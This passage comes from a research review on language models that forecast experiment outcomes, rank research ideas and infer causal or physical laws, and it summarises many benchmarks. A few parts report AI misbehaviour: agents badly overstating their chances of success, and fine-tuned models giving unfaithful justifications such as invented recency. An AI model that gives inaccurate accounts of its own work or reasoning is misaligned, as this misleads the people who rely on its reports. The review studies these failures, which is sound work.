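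A related problem is predicting how well a model will do on a benchmark that has not been built yet, using only a written description. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), language models predicted both the exact score and which of two test set-ups would be harder. Their forecasts were coarse but useful for deciding which benchmarks to build first.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning adds the most when the model's training already covers the field. The same 6,000 pairs raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and was trained on more recent research.

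When the team trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that led to the right answer, accuracy stayed at about 48%. Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, reaching 71% with a model that also explained its choices. But a reader would learn little from some of these explanations about why the model preferred an idea. One version justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Another repeated three or four sentences before answering and still scored 73%.

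Both groups propose using such models to filter ideas before anyone implements them, but neither has measured how much compute this would save in a real project. A model that only predicts which of two ideas will do better also doesn't give the probabilities needed to calculate an experiment's value or to decide that neither idea is worth running.

### Results the model may already have read

A model that has already read a paper can recall its result instead of predicting it, a problem called leakage. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues used test pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 2024, GPT-4.1's training cut-off, and their search tool returned only earlier papers. They also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished experiments. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The system scored higher on the published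 pairs, at 77%, which might mean that leakage had helped. The gap might also reflect the kind of idea, since all the unpublished ones concerned ways of prompting a model.

The main test by Mule and colleagues has less protection against leaked results. They kept the test ideas out of their own training set, but the results had been on public leaderboards, so the original models may have seen them. Both models did much worse on the newer pairs, which reduce this risk.

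Researchers can also check whether a model is remembering scores by hiding names. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a language model estimates a system's missing benchmark score from that system's other scores and those of five similar systems, once with the real names and once with labels such as "Benchmark A". Lower accuracy without the names would suggest that the model was remembering scores, although a name also carries legitimate information about what a benchmark measures.

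### Choosing a training recipe

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses newly generated datasets instead of published results. A program creates a small dataset, such as points on two interleaved spirals, and three recipes for training a small neural network on it. A recipe includes the network's architecture (its type, size and layout) and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training. The test-taker sees the code for the data and the recipes, and predicts which recipe will have the lowest error on new data. The team trained each recipe ten times and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every rival's best run, so the 500 questions leave out close results.

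In some questions the recipes differ only in optimiser, and in others only in architecture. The human result in the table is from the best of ten machine-learning researchers. Each researcher answered 50 questions, and the ten averaged 51%.

| | All questions | Optimiser only | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 87% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 86% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 84% | 38% |
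| GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Best human | 66% | 75% | 64% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Many optimiser questions have a simple answer. The runs are short, so the recipe that moves the weights furthest without becoming unstable tends to win. A basic statistical model that the team trained on similar questions reached 74% overall. Architecture questions require more judgment, and on these Astra did barely better than guessing and worse than the much older GPT-4o. The best human's 64% comes from only 22 questions, so it is weak evidence that people are better at this.

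The models also took little account of the dataset. The team made 25 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair compared the same three recipes, but on different datasets, chosen so that a different recipe won on each. Opus 5 picked the same recipe for both datasets in all 25 pairs. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, got both answers right in three pairs. This is a serious weakness for research, where people often need to know whether a method that worked on one problem will work on another.

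More reasoning made little difference to the scores. Ren and colleagues tested this on 50 questions, too few to detect a difference under about 7 percentage points, so the result may not conflict with the gains that Bansal and colleagues found. Written advice helped weaker models. After Opus 5 had worked through several hundred other questions, the team collected its most reliable rules. Giving GPT-4o up to 20 of these rules, without fine-tuning, raised its accuracy from 53% to 68% on a 50-question subset. The rules didn't help Opus 5.

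### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent also has to judge whether it can carry out an experiment correctly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work, during it and after reading the finished code. In one version, the team told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

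| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Brier score after | Brier score after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.26 |

All of these Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering 50% every time. Reading the code didn't clearly help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. In one task, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the name of a browser setting. Its estimate rose to 82% after it read a plausible-looking solution, but the solution failed.

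Confidence during the work was no better at predicting failure. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. An agent that abandoned an approach whenever its confidence dropped would therefore also abandon approaches that were working.

In research, this kind of overconfidence affects what an agent concludes from a negative result. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a bug in the code would always make it look like a failure. If the code has a 35% chance of being correct, a negative result should lower the chance that the idea works to 39%. An agent that thinks its code has a 73% chance of being correct would lower the idea's chance to 21%, and might drop an idea that is worth retesting. Code for a small machine-learning experiment is probably more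 reliable than code for these software tasks, so the error may be smaller.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine coding contracts each, one at a time, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. Each model could do about half of the tasks chosen for it, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions made sense given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

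Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked on longer software tasks, while Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell. This may be because Barkan's team asked the agent doing the work how confident it was, while Kaddour's team asked a separate agent that was watching. Models trained to reason before answering did no better than the rest. All of these models are older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested, and newer models may judge themselves better.

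The models that made more money on the contracts did so mainly by accepting fewer of them, and got little better at telling which tasks they could do. An agent that became more selective about experiments in the same way would waste fewer runs, but it would still struggle to pick the right ones.

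## Choosing among proposed experiments

An agent that forecasts results poorly might still choose well from a list of proposed experiments. This is hard to test because researchers normally run only the experiment they chose and never find out whether another would have been better. In rTaste, Kanke ran every experiment on the list, including those the agent had ranked last.

### Agents that rank their own ideas

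The study dates from October 2026 and covers six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. It had five steps:

1. An agent reads a recent NLP paper and its code, and can search the literature. Kanke used seven papers, all from August and September 2026, so that agents would find little follow-up work to copy. The agent chooses its own question.
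2. The agent proposes five pilot experiments. For each one it states a hypothesis and sets a threshold that the result has to pass, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points.
3. With the experiments fixed, the agent estimates each one's chance of passing and ranks the five from most to least worth pursuing.
4. A separate agent, running on Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, writes and runs the code for each experiment, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU. It doesn't see the forecasts or the ranking. The code then runs again on a clean machine, and this second run decides whether the experiment passed.
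5. Three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) audit each finished experiment. They also rank the five on each list by the value of the evidence.

For each paper, every model did this once alone and once as a team. In a team, two copies of the model drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth picked and revised the final five. One attempt produced nothing, which left 83 lists with 415 experiments in total.

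An experiment counted as sound if most auditors agreed that the code followed the plan and the evidence was valid. It counted as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 out of 3, and as new if two models that searched the literature found no close earlier work. Three models later judged whether each experiment went beyond the original paper and whether few or no researchers would have thought of it.

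| | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 415 | 100% |
| Sound | 369 | 89% |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 | 47% |
| Also beyond the paper and non-obvious | 73 | 18% |

About three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for Luna and Muse Spark. Working as a team added an average of 0.7 such experiments per list, though the 95% interval (−0.1 to 1.5) includes zero, and raised the average cost of a list from $15 to $24. Most of the proposed experiments were natural next steps. For one paper, on a faster way of generating text, all eight lists from the larger models began with the same check of the paper's correctness argument.

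The agents were better at producing experiments than at ranking them. The experiment an agent ranked first was also the auditors' favourite on 38% of lists, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it was the favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent had written down first (95% interval −8 to 15), so always running the first experiment written down might work just as well. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

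One reason is that the agents mostly kept their ideas in the order they had written them, and they wrote the obvious ones first. Kanke had each model list ten follow-ups from the paper alone. Of the experiments that agents wrote first, 61% matched something on those lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The agents also favoured experiments that went on to pass, with their first choices passing 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. This preference may be reasonable, because an experiment with roughly even odds of passing is more informative than one that will probably fail.

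The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a baseline that gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well as the agent, which had searched the literature and could read the code. Averaging the forecasts of six such copies, one from each model, gave a score of 0.179.

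Comparing the scores of individual models is harder, because each agent set its own thresholds. Astra scored well, at 0.120, partly because only 20% of its experiments passed. Answering 20% every time would have scored 0.16. Luna scored 0.251, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

An experiment can also miss its threshold without being a failure. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, and the reviewing models judged that all four results supported the idea. The three experiments with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth didn't because its agent had set the threshold at 8.

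Language models assigned all of these quality labels, and there is no human baseline. Two of the three auditors were also models under test and had written the code. In a check on one paper, the auditors caught planted defects in eight of ten experiments and raised no false alarms about the originals. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on whether the code followed the plan barely more often than they would by chance. Opus 5.5 judged 28 experiments too close to earlier work, while GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 117.

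The agents knew that all five experiments would run however they ranked them. They might think harder about a ranking that determined how GPU-hours were allocated. A useful follow-up would give agents and people the same budget to divide among their own proposals.

### What makes one proposal better

Kanke's auditors judged the value of experiments after seeing the results. Other studies measure value differently, and the same proposal can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the sparse-attention researcher could either compare six sizes for the window of nearby tokens on standard tests, or try to find out which distant tokens a model needs.

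Experienced colleagues might choose the study of distant tokens because it could teach them more, though they would be guessing at how it would turn out. Reviewers usually score a finished paper, so their scores also reflect its results and writing. They might prefer the window comparison because it is thorough.

The window comparison might also gain citations faster if it gave other people a table of settings to copy. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations to measure judgment. Citations take years to build up, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' contacts, and don't yet exist when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea.

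The last measure is the experiment's actual result. It comes closest to what an agent with limited GPU-hours needs to know, but comparing two proposals this way requires running both experiments.

### Judging proposals on paper

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict researchers' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

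In the first round, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Some disagreements came from misreading the text, and others were about whether a technique would work. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only for preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences, though this estimate is often based on scores from two different people, one for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

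Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Almost all the other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within the margin of error of random guessing. That margin is about 10 percentage points either way because there were so few pairs, so the order of the models is uncertain. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at low effort. The test predates Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

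Some errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, though they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

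A more basic judgment is whether a proposed experiment could answer its question at all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. The 641 papers that reviewers had scored highly for soundness counted as sound, and the 458 with low scores counted as unsound. The benchmark excluded papers with scores in between.

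They asked 12 models, the newest from early 2026, to judge each proposal. One prompt only asked for an assessment, and a stricter one told the model to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the models. The last two are calculated from those averages as in the pilot example, given that 58% of the proposals were sound.

| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Chance of being sound after approval | Chance of being sound after rejection |
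|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Strict | 36% | 20% | 72% | 53% |

With the standard prompt, the models approve most unsound proposals too, so approval means little. A rejection is informative with the standard prompt but means little with the strict one. An agent could reasonably use the standard prompt to discard its worst ideas, but it shouldn't treat approval as a reason to use GPU-hours.

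Models responded very differently to the strict prompt, so a prompt that works as a filter for one model may be useless for another. GPT-5.4 had the best overall balance with the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict prompt, catching 72% of the unsound proposals instead of 28% while still approving 66% of the sound ones.

The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that weren't visible in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

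### When people carry the ideas out

People may judge a proposed experiment differently once it has been run. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea for an NLP project. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers didn't know whether their idea came from an expert or the agent. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could not substantially change the proposed method.

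In an earlier study, reviewers scored the written ideas and rated the AI ideas higher. In the new study, 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores run from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
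| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures and ended up lower. The final ranking is less certain than the drop, because with only 43 projects the remaining differences between the two groups could be due to chance. The correlations between scores before and after the work matter more for choosing among individual ideas. They were mostly weak, and among the AI ideas, higher excitement scores on paper tended to go with lower ones after the ideas were carried out.

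The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the drop. When reviewers read a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work, and some said so. Once they had results, they could see that a method hardly beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which few had mentioned before. Changes made to the projects during the work explain little of the drop. In six projects, all from AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six doesn't change the conclusions.

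Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and every idea was about prompting a model, so the size of the gap may not hold for current models or other kinds of research. The problem with using reviewers' scores of written ideas as the measure is more general. A selector that perfectly predicted those scores would have favoured the AI ideas, with no measurable benefit.

### Letting a model decide what runs

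Where a program can score the outcome, researchers can test a selector by what it achieves. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added one to AIRA-dojo, an agent that searches for better machine-learning programs. AIRA-dojo keeps a tree of the programs it has tried, each with a validation score, which measures performance on data held back from training. Normally it takes the program with the best score, has a language model write one change, runs the result and adds it to the tree. The team altered this procedure as follows:

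1. The language model writes 15 different changes to the best program, without running any of them.
2. The same model compares the changes two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes 14 comparisons. Each time, it reads both plans and both pieces of code, along with earlier programs from the tree and their scores.
3. The agent runs only the winner and adds it to the tree with its score.

Foster and colleagues used comparisons because models had predicted actual scores unreliably in their early tests.

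In a second version, an agent first gets five minutes on the GPU to run pilots, such as training on part of the data or for fewer passes. It then writes up what it found, and a language model uses those notes to choose. The time spent on pilots counts towards the agent's limit.

The team tested both versions on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks. There were ten attempts per task, each with 24 hours on one GPU. A score of 0 matches the worst result of any agent on a task, and 1 matches the best published result. The open model Qwen3.6-27B both wrote the changes and chose between them.

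| How the agent chose a change | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning | 0.711 |
| With pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best validation score | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound that no real agent could reach, because it counts only the winning change's running time. A perfect choice at each step would have added only 0.064, because a selector can choose only among the proposed changes. Reasoning achieved about 40% of that gain and pilots about 70%. Both versions reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours.

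The statistical evidence is thin. A run with either selector had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one on the same task, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%. The time limit also did not include the time the language model spent comparing changes. But for the reasoning version this was only 40 minutes in 24 hours, and subtracting it lowers the score from 0.711 to 0.708.

A separate test shows more clearly how much the pilots helped. The team collected 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs and had models predict which program in each pair had led to the better final result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65–67% of the time by reasoning alone. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments, 83% with thirty minutes and 84% with four hours, so most of the gain came from the first five minutes.

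How an agent shortened the experiment also mattered. Pilots on the full data predicted results better than pilots on a sample. Predictions were less accurate when the agent removed the learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of the training steps over time, or simplified the data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Some programs depend on these features, so a pilot without them doesn't test the same program.

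These results are more encouraging than rTaste's, probably in part because the task is easier. The selector had the scores of earlier, similar programs, and all 15 candidates were to be judged on the same metric. An agent in rTaste had to compare experiments on different questions, without earlier results of its own. It also ranked them in a single answer, while a tournament compares each pair separately.

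### Learning from past decisions

All the selectors so far use judgment that a model already has. Another approach is to teach a model this judgment from records of human decisions. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used research code as the record, because papers mostly leave out what the researchers tried and dropped. Many research teams keep their code in a Git repository, which stores each set of changes with its date.

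The team started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and found 599 with a detailed enough history. A language model read the changes in order and grouped them into 13,271 decisions, such as replacing part of a method or adding a dataset. About 76% of these decisions lasted to the end of the project, 12% were later replaced, and another 12% were abandoned.

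In the main test, a model reads the first one to three decisions in an unfamiliar project and predicts the next. Another model scores the prediction's similarity to the actual decision from 0 to 4, with up to 2 points for naming the right part of the project and up to 2 for the right kind of action. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.33. Written advice that Opus 5 had drawn from 19 other project histories raised this to 1.62. Advice drawn from final papers made no difference on average, which supports the idea that the histories contain something the papers leave out. Gong, Gu and colleagues also trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on the histories. Reinforcement learning with the similarity score as the reward raised its result from 1.20 to 1.51.

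All of these scores are low on a 4-point scale, and they measure how closely a model's choice matches what the researchers did next, not whether the choice was good. Almost a quarter of the researchers' decisions didn't last, so a model that copied them perfectly would copy those too. A model that chose better than the researchers would lose points. The histories also omit ideas that the researchers rejected before writing any code, and much of the choosing happens at that stage.

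Gong, Li and Zhou trained models on journals' publication decisions. They took papers from eight social sciences, reduced each to its research question and theoretical argument, and had models predict which of four journal tiers had published it. Field experts had assigned the journals to tiers. Each field's training set had between 2,094 and 5,593 papers, and all the test papers came out after June 2025.

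Random guessing would score 25%. The best fine-tuned model in each field scored between 55% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. For the field of management, the team also had 48 journal editors and editorial board members rate the same 120 test papers.

| Management papers | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |

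The experts' figure leaves out 31 papers on which their votes tied. As in SoundnessBench, the frontier models rated papers too highly, and six of the eleven never put a paper in the lowest tier. They did much better when comparing two papers. GPT-5.2 picked the one from the higher tier 79% of the time, compared with 84% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, so much of the frontier models' weakness lies in placing a paper on an absolute scale.

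The fine-tuned models' confidence also helped show which predictions to trust. Averaged over the eight fields, their most confident 10% of predictions were right 95% of the time. Training a model to reason in writing before it answered worked less well, reaching 40.3% in management.

The models may have scored well by recognising the topics, theories and ways of framing a question that a field's top journals favour, without judging quality. Gong, Li and Zhou argue against this explanation because the same models scored close to chance before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could have taught them these patterns. When the team cut the descriptions to short statements of the idea, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55% to 49%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33%, which suggests that GPT-4.1-nano had relied heavily on the wording.

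Every paper in the data had also been published, and the descriptions omit the methods and results. A model trained on them might help someone choose a topic that good journals will publish, but its training data would contain no examples of choosing between a 2-hour pilot and a 20-hour test.

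## The assumptions scientists and models bring to data

Models trained on journals' decisions may have learned to recognise quality, or only the topics that journals favour, since the examples fit both. Any finite set of results fits more than one explanation, and a learner that makes no assumptions has no reason to prefer one to another.

### Two rules that fit the same results

Suppose the sparse-attention researcher changes both the optimiser and the batch size (how many examples the model sees per step) in her training recipe, and quality improves. In a run with neither change, it doesn't. These results fit the rule that either change is enough on its own, but they also fit the rule that the model needs both. The two rules predict different results for a run she hasn't done yet, with the new optimiser and the old batch size.

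Bayes' rule gives the probability of a rule *h* after seeing data *D*:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

*P(h)* is the prior, the probability she gave the rule before seeing the data, and *P(D | h)* is how likely the data would be if the rule were true. Both rules make the results of the first two runs equally likely, so those results can't change how much she believes one rule relative to the other. If she was 90% confident at the start that either change is enough, she is still 90% confident after the two runs.

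Now she tries the new optimiser alone, and quality doesn't improve. If a single run gives the right answer 90% of the time, her confidence that the model needs both changes rises from 10% to 50%. It would have risen to 90% if she had started at 50%, but if she had started at zero, no number of runs would have raised it.

The prior is a formal statement of inductive bias. A neural network's architecture and earlier training have a similar effect, because they make it extrapolate in some ways more readily than in others, though it doesn't store a list of rules with probabilities. Some bias is unavoidable. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the no-free-lunch theorem: roughly, if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm beats another on average. So a learner does well only when its assumptions suit the problem.

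### What scientists assume

Scientists rely on some assumptions about explanations and others about experiments.

| Assumption | What it rules out or makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Simpler explanations are more likely | A rule with a new exception for each awkward result |
| Effects have a causal mechanism | A correlation with no plausible route from cause to effect |
| Some quantities are conserved, and laws have symmetries | A law that lets energy appear from nowhere, or that changes with the place or date of the experiment |
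| An experiment should vary one factor at a time | A comparison in which either of two changes could explain the result |
| A good test could fail | An experiment whose result would fit the favoured idea whatever happened |

These assumptions can mislead. If the improvement requires both the new optimiser and the new batch size, adding each one alone to the old recipe shows no gain, and the researcher may drop both. Removing one change at a time from the improved recipe, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation, would show that both matter. But if either change is enough on its own, the ablation makes both look useless, so she needs runs of both kinds.

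The psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task shows why a test should be able to prove a guess wrong. A player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, but the actual rule is any rising numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the task, with a range of hidden rules, to measure confirmation bias in language models.

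### Why good prediction is not enough

Next-token training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. A model that learns one general law earns the same reward as a model that learns many local rules if both make the same predictions. Kepler's laws describe planetary orbits accurately without a theory of the force behind them. Newton's law of gravity also applies to tides and falling objects, but a model trained only to continue orbits gets no extra reward for learning a law that covers them.

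A general language model is also trained on text in which scientists explain and use their assumptions, so it may learn some of them. But its training data includes a great deal of text by people who ignore those assumptions.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small model (109 million parameters) only on orbits, using 10 million simulated solar systems written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems.

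The team then used what they call an inductive bias probe. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future motion depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of this state, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, and examined how the copies extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for planets in similar states, but this one often didn't, and it often gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

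A second test asked for the force on each planet. The true law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. After fine-tuning the model on known forces, the team used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula matching a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

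$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple nearest-neighbour method that had access to the true state recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

That comparison favours the simple method. It is almost impossible to infer a light planet's mass from its path, and the force depends on that mass. The team did reveal two forces from each test system, which should have helped. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law it implied was still wrong.

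Results from the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn enough about the board to predict which moves are legal next. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, then fine-tuned them to draw the board. The drawn board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Distinguishing between two boards with the same legal moves does little to help a model trained only to predict a legal move. Models that did better on the probe also tended to do better on new tasks about the board, such as saying which colour had more pieces.

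These models were all trained only on orbits, moves or similar sequences, so the results don't transfer directly to general language models. Vafa and colleagues ran a much smaller test on three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, labelled "outcome", and had to predict the other forces. Most predictions were poor, even though Newton's law appears throughout the text such models learn from. But the team didn't fine-tune these models or run the full probe on them, and didn't tell them that the outcomes were forces. The test shows that the models failed to recognise where a known law applies, which is a different problem from never having learned it.

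### Either cause or both

A long-running experiment in developmental psychology also uses the researcher's two rules, "either is enough" and "both are needed". A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Any blicket turns it on under the disjunctive (OR) rule, while the conjunctive (AND) rule requires all of them. A player must work out which objects are blickets by trying combinations.

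In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each of up to 32 steps, an agent could put one object on the machine or take one off. With eight objects, there are 512 possible combinations of blickets and rule. A program that calculated expected information gain at every step always found the answer, and it took about the same number of steps under either rule.

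The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with AND than with OR. GPT-4o explored best among them, but much less well than the program. DeepSeek's reasoning model and Google's Gemma 3 sometimes eliminated fewer possibilities than an agent that acted at random.

To separate exploring from interpreting, the team also gave the models the program's complete record of experiments. All of them did better on the AND rule, so poor exploration had caused some of the errors, but only the DeepSeek reasoning model came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o, the best explorer, still did worse on AND than on OR when it had all the evidence it needed. A model can therefore fail at either stage, even if it is good at the other.

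The comparison with people used a three-object version. Players first saw evidence about which rule the machine followed, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. In an earlier study, four-year-olds who had seen evidence for AND applied it to the new objects, while adults tended to go back to OR. Most language models behaved like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the preference for OR from text written by adults, but they didn't test this.

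Models may also resemble adults only on this kind of task. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on problems in which either of two causes can produce an effect. If either rain or a sprinkler could have wet a lawn, learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely. People adjust too little in such cases, but most of the models didn't make this error and reasoned more by rule.

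GX-Chen and colleagues address this by flattening the prior. The model lists possible explanations, a program removes duplicates, and each remaining explanation gets equal weight. The model then chooses actions that eliminate as many explanations as possible, and updates the list after each result. In the earlier example, the researcher would give each explanation 50%, instead of 90% and 10%, before running the deciding experiment. With enough distinct explanations on the list, models explored better and the difference between AND and OR disappeared.

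The right explanation has to be on the list, as in any calculation of expected information gain. That is easy with 512 possibilities, but there is no complete list of reasons why a sparse-attention model might be failing. Giving every explanation equal weight also discards useful knowledge when one is much more likely than another. All the models in this study date from early 2025 or before.

### Discovering altered laws

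In more recent tests, agents must find a whole law by experiment, often one that differs from the law in textbooks. NewtonBench contains 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics, most made by altering known laws. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that frontier models solved about 30% of its complex tasks, and half as many when the measurements contained a little noise.

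DiscoverPhysics tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with strange physics, including invisible particles, an extra dimension, and forces that periodically reverse. In each round, an agent places test particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and gets noisy records of their movement. At the end, it submits an explanation and a program that predicts new movements. To pass, the agent needs a program whose error is below 10% of the natural variation in the movements and an explanation that another language model scores at least 9 out of 10 on a rubric written by people.

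Of 11 models tested in May 2026, the best passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. In these worlds, the agent has to propose something it never observes directly, so adjusting a familiar formula isn't enough. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that it fitted the data without revising its understanding of the world. Open models did about as well with randomly chosen experiments as with those they chose themselves.

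*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 20 sets of tasks based on historical laws and 24 based on relations from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each relation also has an altered version, made, for example, by changing an exponent or adding an interaction between two inputs. In the hardest setting, the model gets no candidate formulas, and it succeeds only if its predictions are accurate and its formula exactly matches the true one.

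The table gives the average success of nine models that saw the results of four preset experiments.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Historical laws | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recently published relations | 21.3% | 8.9% |

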